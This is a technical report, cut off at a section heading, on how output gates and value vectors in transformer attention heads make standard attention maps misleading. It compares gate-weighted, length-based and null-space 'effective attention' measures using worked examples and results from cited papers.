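# Effective and standard attention weights as measures of what an attention head contributes

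## How an attention head works and where the gate sits

An attention head is the part of a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, that carries information from one position in a text to another. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the head computes a row of weights over the tokens up to that point, then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The rows together form a grid called the attention map. These maps are easy to extract and draw, and researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have often started from them. The claim that a head "attends to the subject of the sentence" usually means that someone found large weights on the subject.

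A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. Several operations lie between the weights and what the head adds to the model's computation. Some models released since September 2025 include another, a gate, which is a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output almost to nothing after the head has computed its weights. An effective attention weight is a standard weight corrected for something that happens between the weights and the head's contribution. These corrections don't all account for the same thing, but they start from the same few formulas.

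### From the residual stream to the attention map

A transformer holds one vector for every token, and each layer adds to it. This running sum is the residual stream. If $r_i$ is the vector at position $i$, an attention layer with heads numbered $h$ updates it like this:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \sum_h c_i^{h}$$

The term $c_i^h$ is the head contribution. If it is a zero vector, the head has no effect at position $i$, whatever its attention map looks like.

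The formulas for getting to $c_i$ follow Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities, rewritten here for one head and one token at a time. The layer first normalises $r_i$ to give $x_i$. The head then multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices to make a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_iW_Q, \qquad k_j = x_jW_K, \qquad v_j = x_jW_V$$

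The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together settle how much $i$ draws on $j$. The value is the material drawn. (In many current models several heads share one set of keys and values, an arrangement known as grouped-query attention. Their maps still differ, because their queries do.)

The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, and passes the scores through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

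$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

This $\alpha_{ij}$ is the standard attention weight. The sum stops at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token can use only the tokens before it. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each row sums to one, so a head assigns a full unit of weight even when no token has useful information for it. In many models, most of that weight then goes to an attention sink, often the first token.

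The weights then mix the values, and that mixture is the head's output:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}v_j$$

One step remains. The output projection $W_O$ maps $y_i$ back to the width of the residual stream. Descriptions of transformers usually join the outputs of all heads end to end and multiply them by one large matrix, but as Qiu and colleagues point out, this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results. So for a single head without a gate:

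$$c_i = y_iW_O = \sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}\,(v_jW_O)$$

The vector $v_jW_O$ is the projected value of token $j$, which is what the head would write if it attended to that token alone. Each term in this formula is the attention weight times the projected value, so a token with a weight of 0.67 contributes very little if its projected value is tiny.

Doubts about reading attention maps as explanations predate gates. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the dispute to 2019, when Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights very different from the learned ones could lead to identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that deleting highly attended tokens often changed little. According to Kadem and Zheng, Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that year separated two properties that people had conflated: whether an explanation looks sensible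 to a human (plausibility) and whether it matches what the model actually computes (faithfulness). A map can be plausible without being faithful. The dispute led researchers to rely more on removing heads and measuring what changed, and to use maps more modestly, as a source of hypotheses.

### The output gate

Qiu and colleagues added one operation to this pipeline and tried it in many places. In their notation

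$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

where $Y$ is whatever the gate acts on, $X$ is the normalised residual stream, $W$ is a new learned matrix, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A value near 1 lets an entry of $Y$ through and a value near 0 all but erases it.

They tested five gate positions in a model trained on 400 billion tokens. The model has 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any token. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. The last column follows from the formulas above.

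| Position | What the gate multiplies | Perplexity | Alters the head's own map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 6.026 | – |
| G1 | the head's output $y_i$ | 5.761 | no |
| G2 | the values | 5.820 | no |
| G3 | the keys | 6.016 | yes |
| G4 | the queries | 5.981 | yes |
| G5 | the layer's output, after $W_O$ | 6.017 | no |

G1 performed best, and released models have adopted that position. In this report, "output gate" means a gate at G1. Extra parameters don't account for the gain, because adding sixteen query heads added as many parameters as the G1 gate (201 million) but lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

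Part of Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that, without a gate, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are applied consecutively and collapse into a single linear map, which a gate between them prevents. G5 comes after both matrices, and G3 and G4 act on neither, which is consistent with their poor results. The other part is that the learned output gates are mostly close to zero and depend on the token that is attending, whereas a gate at G2 depends on the token being attended to.

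Gates also differ in grain. A headwise gate is one number $g_i$ per head and token, so it scales the whole contribution:

$$c_i = g_i\sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}\,(v_jW_O)$$

An elementwise gate has one number for each channel of $y_i$ (128 per head in these experiments), and it cannot move outside the sum in the same way. It sits between the value and the output projection:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}\,\big((g_i \odot v_j)W_O\big)$$

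A headwise gate scales a head's output without changing its direction. An elementwise gate can also change the direction, because it may suppress the channels that carry one token's value and keep those that carry another's. The two perform almost equally well. The headwise gate reached a perplexity of 5.792 with 1.6 million extra parameters, and the elementwise gate reached 5.761 with 201 million. Qiu and colleagues found that giving each head its own gate mattered more than the choice between the two.

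In multiple-instance learning, where a model classifies a whole bag of items at once, "gated attention" refers to an unrelated method in which the gate helps compute the attention weights themselves.

### The map comes before the gate

The formula for $\alpha_{ij}$ does not include $g_i$, so the attention map is the same whatever the gate's value. For example, a head with a headwise gate might have the row of weights from before, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the input to the sigmoid is 4, the gate is 0.98 and nearly all of the head's output passes through. If the input is −4, the gate is 0.018 and the head contributes about 1/55 as much.

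On a given input, a head's gate does not affect that head's own attention map. However, a closed gate changes the residual stream, and later layers compute their queries and keys from that stream, so their maps can change. Training with gates also produces different maps from training without them, most visibly at the attention sink.

Qwen3-Next is an Alibaba model that was added to Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library on 10 September 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Huawei (2025) publishes a version of the Transformers code for this model, adapted to Huawei's own chips. In that version, a single projection, twice as wide as the queries alone would need, produces both the queries and the gate inputs. An attention routine then takes the queries, keys and values and returns the mixed values and the attention weights. The code multiplies the mixed values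 by the sigmoid of the gate and applies the output projection, but it does not change the attention weights, so the weights it returns are pre-gate weights.

Huawei's version returns no attention weights. Its attention routine is a fused kernel, a single optimised operation that returns an empty placeholder where the weights would be. Users who request the weights get a warning that advises switching to the slower "eager" routine. vLLM, a popular engine for running models, has the same order of operations in its Qwen3-Next code and returns only the projected output. Depending on the software, someone studying this model therefore gets either an ungated attention map or none at all.

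Interpretability tools can leave out the gate. In the *qwen3_next module* of TransformerLens, a library for analyzing models' internals, the step that prepares the weights for analysis keeps only the query half of the doubled projection. That half is the right one for studying how the attention map arises, but the gate's weights are in the discarded half.

The code also shows that Qwen3-Next's gate is elementwise, not headwise. Both Huawei's version and vLLM's give each head as many gate inputs as it has channels, so any single "gate value" for a Qwen3-Next head is an average or some other summary over its channels. The literature is unreliable on this point; for example, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the gate as a headwise factor and gives the gate matrix a single output column per head.

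### Which models have gates

Most open models up to 2025, including Llama 3 and the original Qwen3, have no output gate. Among those that do, the best documented are these:

| Model | Gate | Layers with a softmax map |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | elementwise | 12 of 48 |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | elementwise | 15 of 60 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | headwise | 45 of 45 |
| Trinity Large | elementwise | 60 of 60 |

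The layer counts for the two Qwen models and Arcee AI's Trinity Large come from Raschka, who keeps a gallery of open model architectures. The evidence for the gate in Qwen3.5 is again from code. MaxText, a library for training and running large models, imports Qwen3-Next's full-attention layer for Qwen3.5. Qwen3-Coder-Next also has gated attention, and Fu and colleagues classify Qwen3.6 as a gated-attention model too.

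*Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) adopts a headwise gate because three quarters of the attention layers in the model's repeating blocks see only the last 512 tokens, and sometimes a head has no useful token in that window to put its weight on. Another known remedy is a learned sink, an extra trainable entry in the softmax. StepFun compared the two in a model with 100 billion parameters, and the gate averaged 64.4 over six benchmarks against 62.5 for the sink.

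Other developers chose the sink. Fu and colleagues list OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 in that camp, and write the modified softmax, for scores $s_j$, as

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m) + \exp(\text{sink})}$$

The learned sink has no value vector, so weight that goes to it adds nothing to the output, and the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. An attention map therefore shows when the sink reduces a head's output, but it may not show an equal reduction by a gate, because the gated head's row of weights still sums to one.

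The list of gated models grew during 2026. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) records gated attention in Meta's Muse Spark Open, added in October. It also records a gated form of multi-head latent attention (which compresses keys and values to save memory) in Fireworks' Ember-1, which inherits its design from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The entries don't give the granularity of these gates. Qwen3.8 27B continues Qwen's hybrid layout, so it probably has an output gate, but this is unconfirmed.

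"Hybrid" here means that most layers have no softmax map. In Qwen3-Next, three out of every four attention layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, a kind of linear attention that folds each token into a running state of fixed size and never computes a row of weights over earlier tokens. A complete set of attention maps for Qwen3-Next, gated or not, therefore covers only a quarter of the layers that move information between tokens. The Gated DeltaNet layers have a different kind of gate. In MaxText's description, the layer's output is normalised and then multiplied by a SiLU term, $z\,\sigma(z)$, which can exceed 1 or fall below 0. Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counts 15 models of this general hybrid type among the 101 in his gallery.

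## Multiplying attention by the gate

Because attention maps leave out the output gate, the simplest correction is to multiply it back in. For a headwise gate this is exact, because the factor $g_i$ in the head contribution can move inside the sum:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \le i}(g_i\alpha_{ij})\,(v_jW_O)$$

The product $g_i\alpha_{ij}$ is the gate-weighted attention from position $i$ to position $j$. It is the coefficient on token $j$'s projected value in what the head adds to the residual stream.

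A row of standard weights sums to one, so the products in that row sum to the gate $g_i$, and none of them can exceed it. With a gate of 0.018, the earlier row of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 becomes roughly 0.012, 0.004 and 0.002.

The rest of the row, $1-g_i$, contributes nothing, much like weight on a learned sink. *Step 3.5 Flash* derives the connection. Let $s_{ij}$ be the scaled score for token $j$, $Z_i$ the denominator of the softmax, and $z_i$ the input to the gate's sigmoid. Since $g_i = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$,

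$$g_i\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{Z_i + e^{-z_i}Z_i}$$

The second term in the denominator acts as an extra token with an empty value. With a gate input of −4, that term takes 98% of the row. In gpt-oss the corresponding term is one learned constant per head, whereas here it changes with the token that is attending. (*Step 3.5 Flash* prints the exponent as $-g_i$, the gate's value after the sigmoid. This looks like a slip, because the factor could then only lie between 0.5 and 0.73.)

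Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) object in *Affine-Scaled Attention* that attention weights must still sum to one under a gate of this kind. This is true of the weights the softmax produces. But their own method multiplies each row of weights by a scale computed from the input, then adds a small constant to every weight. Without the constant, the head's output would be the same as with a headwise gate equal to that scale. Whether a gated row sums to one therefore depends on whether the gate counts as part of the weights.

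### Two heads in two orders

Suppose that two heads in one layer both attend from a verb to its subject.

| Head | Standard weight on the subject | Gate | Gate-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

By standard weight, A ranks three times above B. By gate-weighted attention, B ranks more than five times above A. B's gate is 16 times as large as A's, which more than makes up for A's threefold lead in attention. A would need a gate of about 0.27 to draw level. (All this assumes that the two heads' projected values for the subject are about equally long, which need not be true.)

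The numbers are invented, but output gates make heads like A possible. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes output gating as a way for a head to do approximately nothing without attending to a null token. Readers of attention maps from ungated models can learn to discount heads that put most of their weight on such a token. A gated head can keep its weight on the subject while adding almost nothing, so its map looks like that of a head that contributes.

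### What stays the same and what changes

A headwise gate multiplies every weight in a row by the same number. This table lists the consequences for the usual comparisons:

| What someone compares | Effect of multiplying by a headwise gate |
|---|---|
| Source tokens, for one head at one query position | Order and relative shares stay the same |
| Source tokens, after averaging over heads or query positions | Order can change |
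| Query positions, for one head | Order can change |
| Heads, in the same layer or in different layers | Order can change |

The first row of the table matters for retrieval heads, which copy information from a long context into the model's answer. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, find them with a score that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024. They hide a sentence of $N$ tokens, the "needle", in a long text and ask a question that the needle answers. Each time the model outputs a token, they check whether the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle:

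$$RS_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \text{hit}_t$$

Here $\text{hit}_t$ is 1 if the largest weight at step $t$ is on the copied token and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is a limit of 50 output tokens. Patel and colleagues score each head on 600 examples per language and count it as a retrieval head if it averages at least 0.01. In Qwen2.5 7B, 203 of 784 heads met this threshold in at least one of five languages.

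None of the three main models they studied has an output gate, so the gate was not a problem for them. In a gated model it would be, and multiplying the attention weights by the gate would not help. A sigmoid never reaches exactly zero, so the largest weight in a row is still the largest after the multiplication. A head that hits every token of the needle therefore scores 1 whether its gate is 0.9 or 0.001.

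One fix would be to weight each hit by the gate, replacing $\text{hit}_t$ with $g_t\,\text{hit}_t$. A head that hits every time with a gate of 0.05 would then score 0.05 instead of 1. That is still above the threshold of 0.01, so the threshold would also have to change.

Scores that add up attention respond to the gate without any such repair. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, use one for models that take in text, images, video and sound. For each head, they add up the attention from each question token to the passage that holds the answer, and average this over the question's tokens. They then subtract the result for an uninformative question about the same material, to remove attention the passage would receive anyway, and rank the heads by the difference.

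With an output gate, this subtraction would be harder to interpret, because the gate depends on the token that is attending and a different question has different tokens. Suppose a head gives the passage 0.5 of its attention under the real question and 0.2 under the uninformative one, so its score is 0.3. If its gate is 0.1 under the real question and 0.6 under the other, the gate-weighted score is 0.05 − 0.12, or −0.07. The head attends more to the passage because of the real question but passes on more of the passage under the uninformative one, and a single score can show only one of these effects.

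When attention maps are averaged over heads, weighting them by the gate can reverse the ranking of source tokens. If the rest of each head's weight in the earlier example falls on an adverb, A gives 0.90 to the subject and 0.10 to the adverb, and B gives 0.30 to the subject and 0.70 to the adverb. The plain average is 0.60 for the subject and 0.40 for the adverb, but the gate-weighted average is 0.14 for the subject and 0.28 for the adverb. The gates leave the ranking within each head unchanged, but B, which puts more weight on the adverb, now counts for far more than A in the average.

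### One gate per channel

Qwen3-Next and Trinity Large have elementwise gates, so there is no single factor to multiply a head's attention weights by. In *TSGate*, a paper on gated attention in image generators, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the product separately for each channel. In channel $c$ the coefficients are $g_{ic}\,\alpha_{ij}$, which sum to $g_{ic}$ over the source tokens. A head with 128 channels therefore has 128 gate-weighted maps, which all rank the source tokens in the same order but have different totals.

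The effect of a gate depends on which channels the head is using, so averaging the 128 gates and treating the mean as a headwise gate can misrepresent how much of the head's output gets through. In a head with two channels and gates of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean gate is 0.5, but only a tenth of the output gets through if it lies entirely along the second channel.

An alternative is to compare the length of the head's output after gating with its length before:

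$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert g_i \odot y_i\rVert}{\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

For a headwise gate this ratio is exactly $g_i$. For an elementwise gate it depends on the output, as it should:

| Output before the gate | Mean gate | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The two measures disagree even when the head uses both channels equally, because length is calculated from a sum of squares, and the channel with the open gate contributes most of that sum.

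Measurements on trained models also suggest that the mean gate is a poor measure of how much gating shrinks a head's output. Qiu and colleagues report that gating lowered the mean absolute value of the heads' outputs from 0.71 to 0.05, a ratio of 0.07, while the mean score of their elementwise gate was 0.116. They don't say which model the first two numbers come from, so the comparison is only rough. If all three numbers come from the same model, the gates are lower where the outputs are larger. That could happen between channels of one head, or because layers with large outputs have smaller gates.

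A more direct check compared multiplying the outputs by the real gates with multiplying them by the average gate score. The real gates pushed more values below 0.01 and below 0.001, so the average misses some of the gates' selectivity.

The ratio of lengths also has a weakness, since it leaves out the output projection. Suppose that $W_O$ sends both channels to the same direction in the residual stream, the first with a factor of 1 and the second with a factor of −1. Without gates, an output of (1, 0.9) contributes 0.1 because the channels nearly cancel. With gates of 0.9 and 0.1, it contributes 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81, about eight times as much, even though both gates are below 1. The ratio before projection is 0.67, which wrongly suggests that the gates reduce the contribution. It is safer to compare lengths after projection, $\lVert (g_i \odot y_i)W_O\rVert$ against $\lVert y_iW_O\rVert$, though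 this ratio can exceed 1.

Elementwise gates can also break the rule that gating never changes how the tokens in a row rank by contribution. Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to a token whose value is (1, 0) and 0.6 to a token whose value is (0, 1), and that the projection preserves lengths. Before gating, the second token contributes more. If the gate multiplies the first coordinate by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, the contributions become 0.36 and 0.06, so the first token contributes six times as much as the second.

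Zhang and colleagues write that an output gate does not selectively rescale text tokens relative to image tokens within the same operation. This is true of the coefficients in any one channel, but not in general of the vectors those coefficients multiply. If the values of text tokens lie mostly in channels with open gates, an elementwise gate will increase the contribution of text tokens relative to image tokens without changing the attention map.

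### How far trained gates close

How much this matters depends on how small gates are in practice. The best published figures are the mean gate scores that Qiu and colleagues measured on held-out text for variants of the 15-billion-parameter model described earlier.

| Gate | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Output gate, elementwise | 0.116 |
| Output gate, headwise | 0.172 |
| Output gate, elementwise, shared by all heads | 0.271 |
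| Output gate that ignores the input | 0.335 |
| Gate on the values, elementwise | 0.221 |

For the headwise gate, the mean score is also the mean row sum of gate-weighted attention, so the gate removes on average about 83% of the weight in that model's attention maps before the output projection. The elementwise gate's mean score can't be interpreted this way, for the reasons above. Most output gates are close to zero and a few are much larger than the mean, so a typical gate is smaller than the mean.

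Weighting attention by the gate can reorder heads only if the gates differ from one another, however low their average is. If every gate in the model were 0.172, gate-weighted attention would be the standard map multiplied by a constant, and all comparisons would stay the same. The variant with shared gates offers some evidence that gates do differ. When Qiu and colleagues forced all heads in a layer to use the same gate scores, the scores rose in most layers and perplexity rose by 0.04. They conclude that different heads need different amounts of suppression. This is consistent with the gate changing how heads rank, but the evidence is indirect because they did not publish such a ranking with and without the gate.

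The gated outputs were about as large as those of the ungated baseline, because the outputs before the gate were much larger. So a mean gate of 0.116 also doesn't mean that heads in gated models contribute about a ninth as much as heads in ungated models.

### Gates on the values

A gate can also act on the values before the head mixes them. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) describes an output gate as multiplying the rows of the attention weight matrix, and a gate on the values as multiplying its columns.

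Multiplying columns does change the order within a row. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, proves a short lemma that separates the two things such a gate does. Let $g_j$ be a single non-negative number for each source token, and let $Z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}g_j$. If $Z_i$ is above zero, then

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,g_j\,v_j = Z_i\sum_j \tilde\alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,g_j}{Z_i}$$

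The proof consists of multiplying and dividing each term by $Z_i$. The new weights $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ are non-negative and sum to one, so they form an ordinary attention row. Gating the values is therefore equivalent to using these new weights and then multiplying the whole output by $Z_i$, which shrinks it.

Multiplying attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 by value gates of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 gives 0.067, 0.216 and 0.045, which sum to $Z_i = 0.328$. Dividing by $Z_i$ gives new weights of 0.20, 0.66 and 0.14, so the second token now has the largest weight instead of the first. An argmax retrieval score computed from the products would reflect this change, but not the drop in total weight from 1 to about a third.

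A headwise output gate is the special case in which every $g_j$ in the row has the same value. Then $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ equals $\alpha_{ij}$, and the gate only scales the head's output. Wang distinguishes abstention, where a head withholds its output because nothing in the context is relevant, from noise filtering, where it suppresses particular values because of what they contain. In these terms, a headwise output gate can abstain but cannot filter individual values. The two-channel example showed that this is not strictly true of other output gates.

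Wang also trained models to find out how much each part is worth. A learned sink supplied abstention alone, and adding a value gate on top of it supplied filtering. The figures are reductions in validation loss, averaged over three training runs:

| Model size | Learned sink | Further gain from a gate on the value's length | Further gain from a gate on the value's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M parameters | 0.0185 | −0.0008 | 0.0036 |
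| 50M | 0.0068 | 0.0030 | 0.0065 |
| 124M | 0.0052 | 0.0036 | 0.0054 |
| 350M | 0.0103 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 |

The gain from filtering mostly grows with model size, but the figures for the largest models are noisy. The learned sink's 0.0103 has a standard error of 0.0084, so it is plausible but uncertain that filtering matters as much as abstention at that size. Also, 350 million parameters is small by current standards.

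In another variant, Wang let the gate change only the attention weights, so that rows still summed to one. The gate opened almost fully during training and brought no benefit. In these models, at least, changing the relative weights was useful only when the gate could also reduce the output. Renormalising a corrected attention map so that its rows sum to one would discard that reduction.

Wang measures how much reordering a value gate does by the spread of the gates across a row, weighted by attention. The spread is zero if the gate is the same for every attended token. In the example with gates of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.34, which is large for numbers between 0 and 1.

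### Raw weights in studies of gated models

Studies of gated models have mostly used standard weights, which is sometimes the right choice. Qiu and colleagues report how much attention the first token receives, as do Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*. Hang, Yao and colleagues found that adding gates sharply reduced this attention in models initialized with unusually small parameters. Both teams wanted to know whether training with gates removes attention sinks, which is a question about the softmax. Multiplying by the gate would obscure the answer, because a small product could mean either that the sink was gone or only that the gate was closed.

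*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) looks for retrieval heads in six hybrid models, which combine full attention layers with layers that need less compute. It scores each head in the full attention layers by how much attention goes from the end of the prompt to the needle, and keeps the top two heads per model for further analysis. The same procedure would rank Qwen3-Next's heads by their attention before the gate is applied. Since it keeps only two heads, a single head like A could displace one that does the copying.

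Zhang and colleagues are unusually explicit that their attention metrics use softmax probabilities from before the gate, averaged over heads. Their main metric is the share of image tokens' attention that goes to the text prompt. They compare an ungated model, a model with a standard elementwise gate, and their own design, TSGate, in which the gate also depends on how far image generation has progressed.

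At the first and noisiest step, in one layer, TSGate's share was 15.9 percentage points (103% in relative terms) above the standard gated model's and 7.8 points above the ungated model's. These differences imply shares of roughly 31% for TSGate, 15% for the standard gate and 24% without a gate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger interaction with the text early on.

TSGate's higher attention share suggests that it attends more strongly to the text than the ungated model does, but how much of the text's content gets through depends on the gates. If TSGate's gates let through less than about three quarters of the heads' output at that step, its gate-weighted share would be lower than the ungated model's. This estimate treats the gate as a single factor, which is only a rough guide for an elementwise gate. The quality scores don't follow the attention shares. On short, unstructured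 prompts, the ungated model scored 55.5 out of 100 for matching the prompt, the standard gated model 59.0, and TSGate 60.7. The standard gated model scored higher than the ungated model even though it attended to the text least of all.

Their better evidence comes from a test that doesn't involve attention weights. In the trained TSGate model, they reversed the order in which the time-dependent part of the gate changes during generation and left everything else the same. The score on the same prompts fell by 2.6 points.

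## What the value vectors do to an attention weight

An attention map leaves out the projected values, $v_jW_O$, even after it is multiplied by the gate. These vectors can be long or short, can point in similar or opposing directions, and can cancel one another. Researchers have proposed corrections for cancellation (2019), length (2020) and direction (2026). They developed all three on models without output gates, so it isn't obvious how any of the corrections behaves with a gate.

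### Weights that cancel

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether one can work back from a head's output to the attention weights that produced it. For long inputs, one can't. Suppose that the head's values have $d_v$ channels and that the row of weights covers $n$ tokens. Stack the $n$ projected values as the rows of a matrix $T$, so that a row of weights $a$ produces the output $aT$. All the projected values came through the same $d_v$ channels, so at most $d_v$ of them are linearly independent. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some are combinations of others, and there are non-zero rows $\tilde a$ for which $\tilde aT = 0$. These rows make up the left null space of $T$, which has at least $n - d_v$ dimensions. Adding any of them changes the weights but not the output:

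$$(a + \tilde a)T = aT$$

A real attention row must also be positive and sum to one. Keeping the sum at one removes at most one more dimension from the space of changes that leave the output the same. Keeping the weights positive rules out large changes but not small ones, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. So if $n$ exceeds $d_v + 1$, infinitely many valid rows generally give the same output.

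*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, which counts an alternative row of weights only if the head could have computed it. This makes it less clear that a head could have had a different map, but it doesn't affect the argument that part of the existing row has no influence on the output.

Brunner and colleagues remove that part:

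$$a^{\perp} = a - \text{Projection}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(a)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}(T)$ is the left null space, and $a^{\perp}$ is the null-space effective attention. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) compute it by taking the singular value decomposition of each head's value matrix, finding the left singular vectors whose singular values are zero, and subtracting the row's projection onto them. This roughly doubled the time they needed to evaluate a model.

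For example, take a head with one channel and three tokens. The projected values are 1, −1 and 0, and the attention weights are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so the output is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Weights of 0.88, 0.03 and 0.09 would give the same output. The original row splits into two parts:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
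| Null-space part | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Effective part | 0.425 | −0.425 | 0 | 0.85 |

The correction works well for token 3, whose value is zero and whose weight is now zero too. The other two weights are harder to interpret. Token 2 started with a weight of 0.05, and its new weight equals token 1's in magnitude. But deleting token 1's term from the sum lowers the output from 0.85 to −0.05, whereas deleting token 2's term only raises it to 0.90. Null-space effective attention doesn't measure what each token contributed. It is the row of weights with the smallest norm that gives the right output, and it uses every token whose value can help produce that output.

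This matters more as texts get longer. With 128 channels and 8,000 tokens, all effective rows lie in a space of at most 128 dimensions. If a head puts all its weight on one token, that token's effective weight, averaged over all 8,000 choices of the token, is at most 128/8,000, or 0.016, because the diagonal entries of a projection matrix sum to its rank. The head still writes the token's projected value in full. In a long text, a token with an effective weight of 0.016 could therefore have received all of the head's attention.

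### Separators and punctuation in BERT

The published measurements use much shorter texts. Most come from BERT, an early Google transformer in which tokens can attend in both directions and each head has 64 channels. Every BERT input begins with a classification token, and each segment ends with a separator token. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that separators receive a lot of attention in BERT's middle layers, and suggested that heads attend to separators when their usual function does not apply.

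Brunner and colleagues applied their correction to the same Wikipedia passages. It changed nothing for inputs of up to 64 tokens, as the theory predicts, but the corrected and standard weights became less correlated as inputs grew beyond that length. Averaged over heads, the corrected weights no longer peaked on separators in the middle layers or on punctuation in the last layers. In one head that they examined closely on a single passage, the weight on separators and the classification token vanished, and the largest off-diagonal weight now linked the verb "make" to a pronoun 48 positions away, which referred to the same people as the verb's object. They warn against concluding much from a single case.

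Sun and Marasović tested the idea on five language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning BERT for each. They used a classifier to sort attention maps by visual pattern. Vertical stripes mean many tokens attend to the same few, mostly separators. Blocks mean tokens attend within their own sentence. The table gives the estimated percentage of maps with each pattern, counting maps with both stripes and a diagonal as striped.

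| Task | Stripes, standard | Stripes, effective | Blocks, standard | Blocks, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 43.1 | 14.3 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 46.7 | 16.6 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 43.1 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6 | 15.4 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 37.3 | 14.2 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

In every task except sentiment, stripes became much rarer and blocks much more common. (The standard figures for RTE and QNLI match in four of the five original categories, so one row may be a copying error.) Sun and Marasović also measured what the classification token attends to in the last layer. Separators and punctuation generally lost weight under the correction, and nouns, pronouns and verbs gained some. The weight on the classification token stayed about the same, unlike in Brunner and colleagues' example.

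The fall in stripes on MRPC from 47% to 17% is surprising, because the correction should do nothing to an input of 64 tokens or fewer, and inputs in the task's development set average 58 tokens by Brunner and colleagues' count. Sun and Marasović define sequence length as the maximum input length, which they set to 128, so they may have included the padding that fills out shorter inputs. Padding receives no attention, but its value vectors would enlarge the null space, and the projection could then move weight onto the padding. If so, some of the change in the maps comes from padding. Another problem is that the pattern classifier learned from standard maps, which have no negative weights.

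### Making the weights sum to one again

The effective weights in the three-token example sum to zero and one of them is negative, so they no longer describe how a head divides its attention. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, consider this a serious defect because people can't easily interpret a mixture with negative weights. They fix it by adding a column of ones to $T$ before computing the null space, so that the projection removes only those parts of the row that affect neither the output nor the row's sum. They call the result efficient attention.

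In the example, the efficient attention weights are 0.758, −0.092 and 0.333. They sum to one and the output is still 0.85, but the second weight is negative. Naim and Asher give a proof by induction that efficient attention never contains negative weights, but this example is a counterexample. Efficient attention also gives a third of the weight to token 3, which contributes nothing and had an original weight of only 0.05.

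Brunner and colleagues had considered adding the column of ones to $T$ but decided against it. Only $T$ determines whether part of an attention row affects the output, so a correction that also preserves the row's sum has to keep some parts that have no effect. They add that the sign of an effective weight may itself be informative.

Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on text classifiers with a single attention layer between an encoder and a decoder, not on full transformers. On four datasets, replacing the standard weights with efficient attention left the predictions almost unchanged. But the algebra guarantees an identical output, so this result confirms that they computed the projection correctly and provides little evidence about whether the new weights explain more than Brunner and colleagues' do.

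Another difficulty is that neither version changes with the gate in gated models. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so neither a headwise nor an elementwise gate can make independent values dependent, and the null space stays the same as long as $W_O$ doesn't lose any channels. A head therefore has the same effective attention with a gate of 0.001 as with a gate of 0.999. Accounting for a headwise gate requires multiplying by it separately.

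### The length of the projected value

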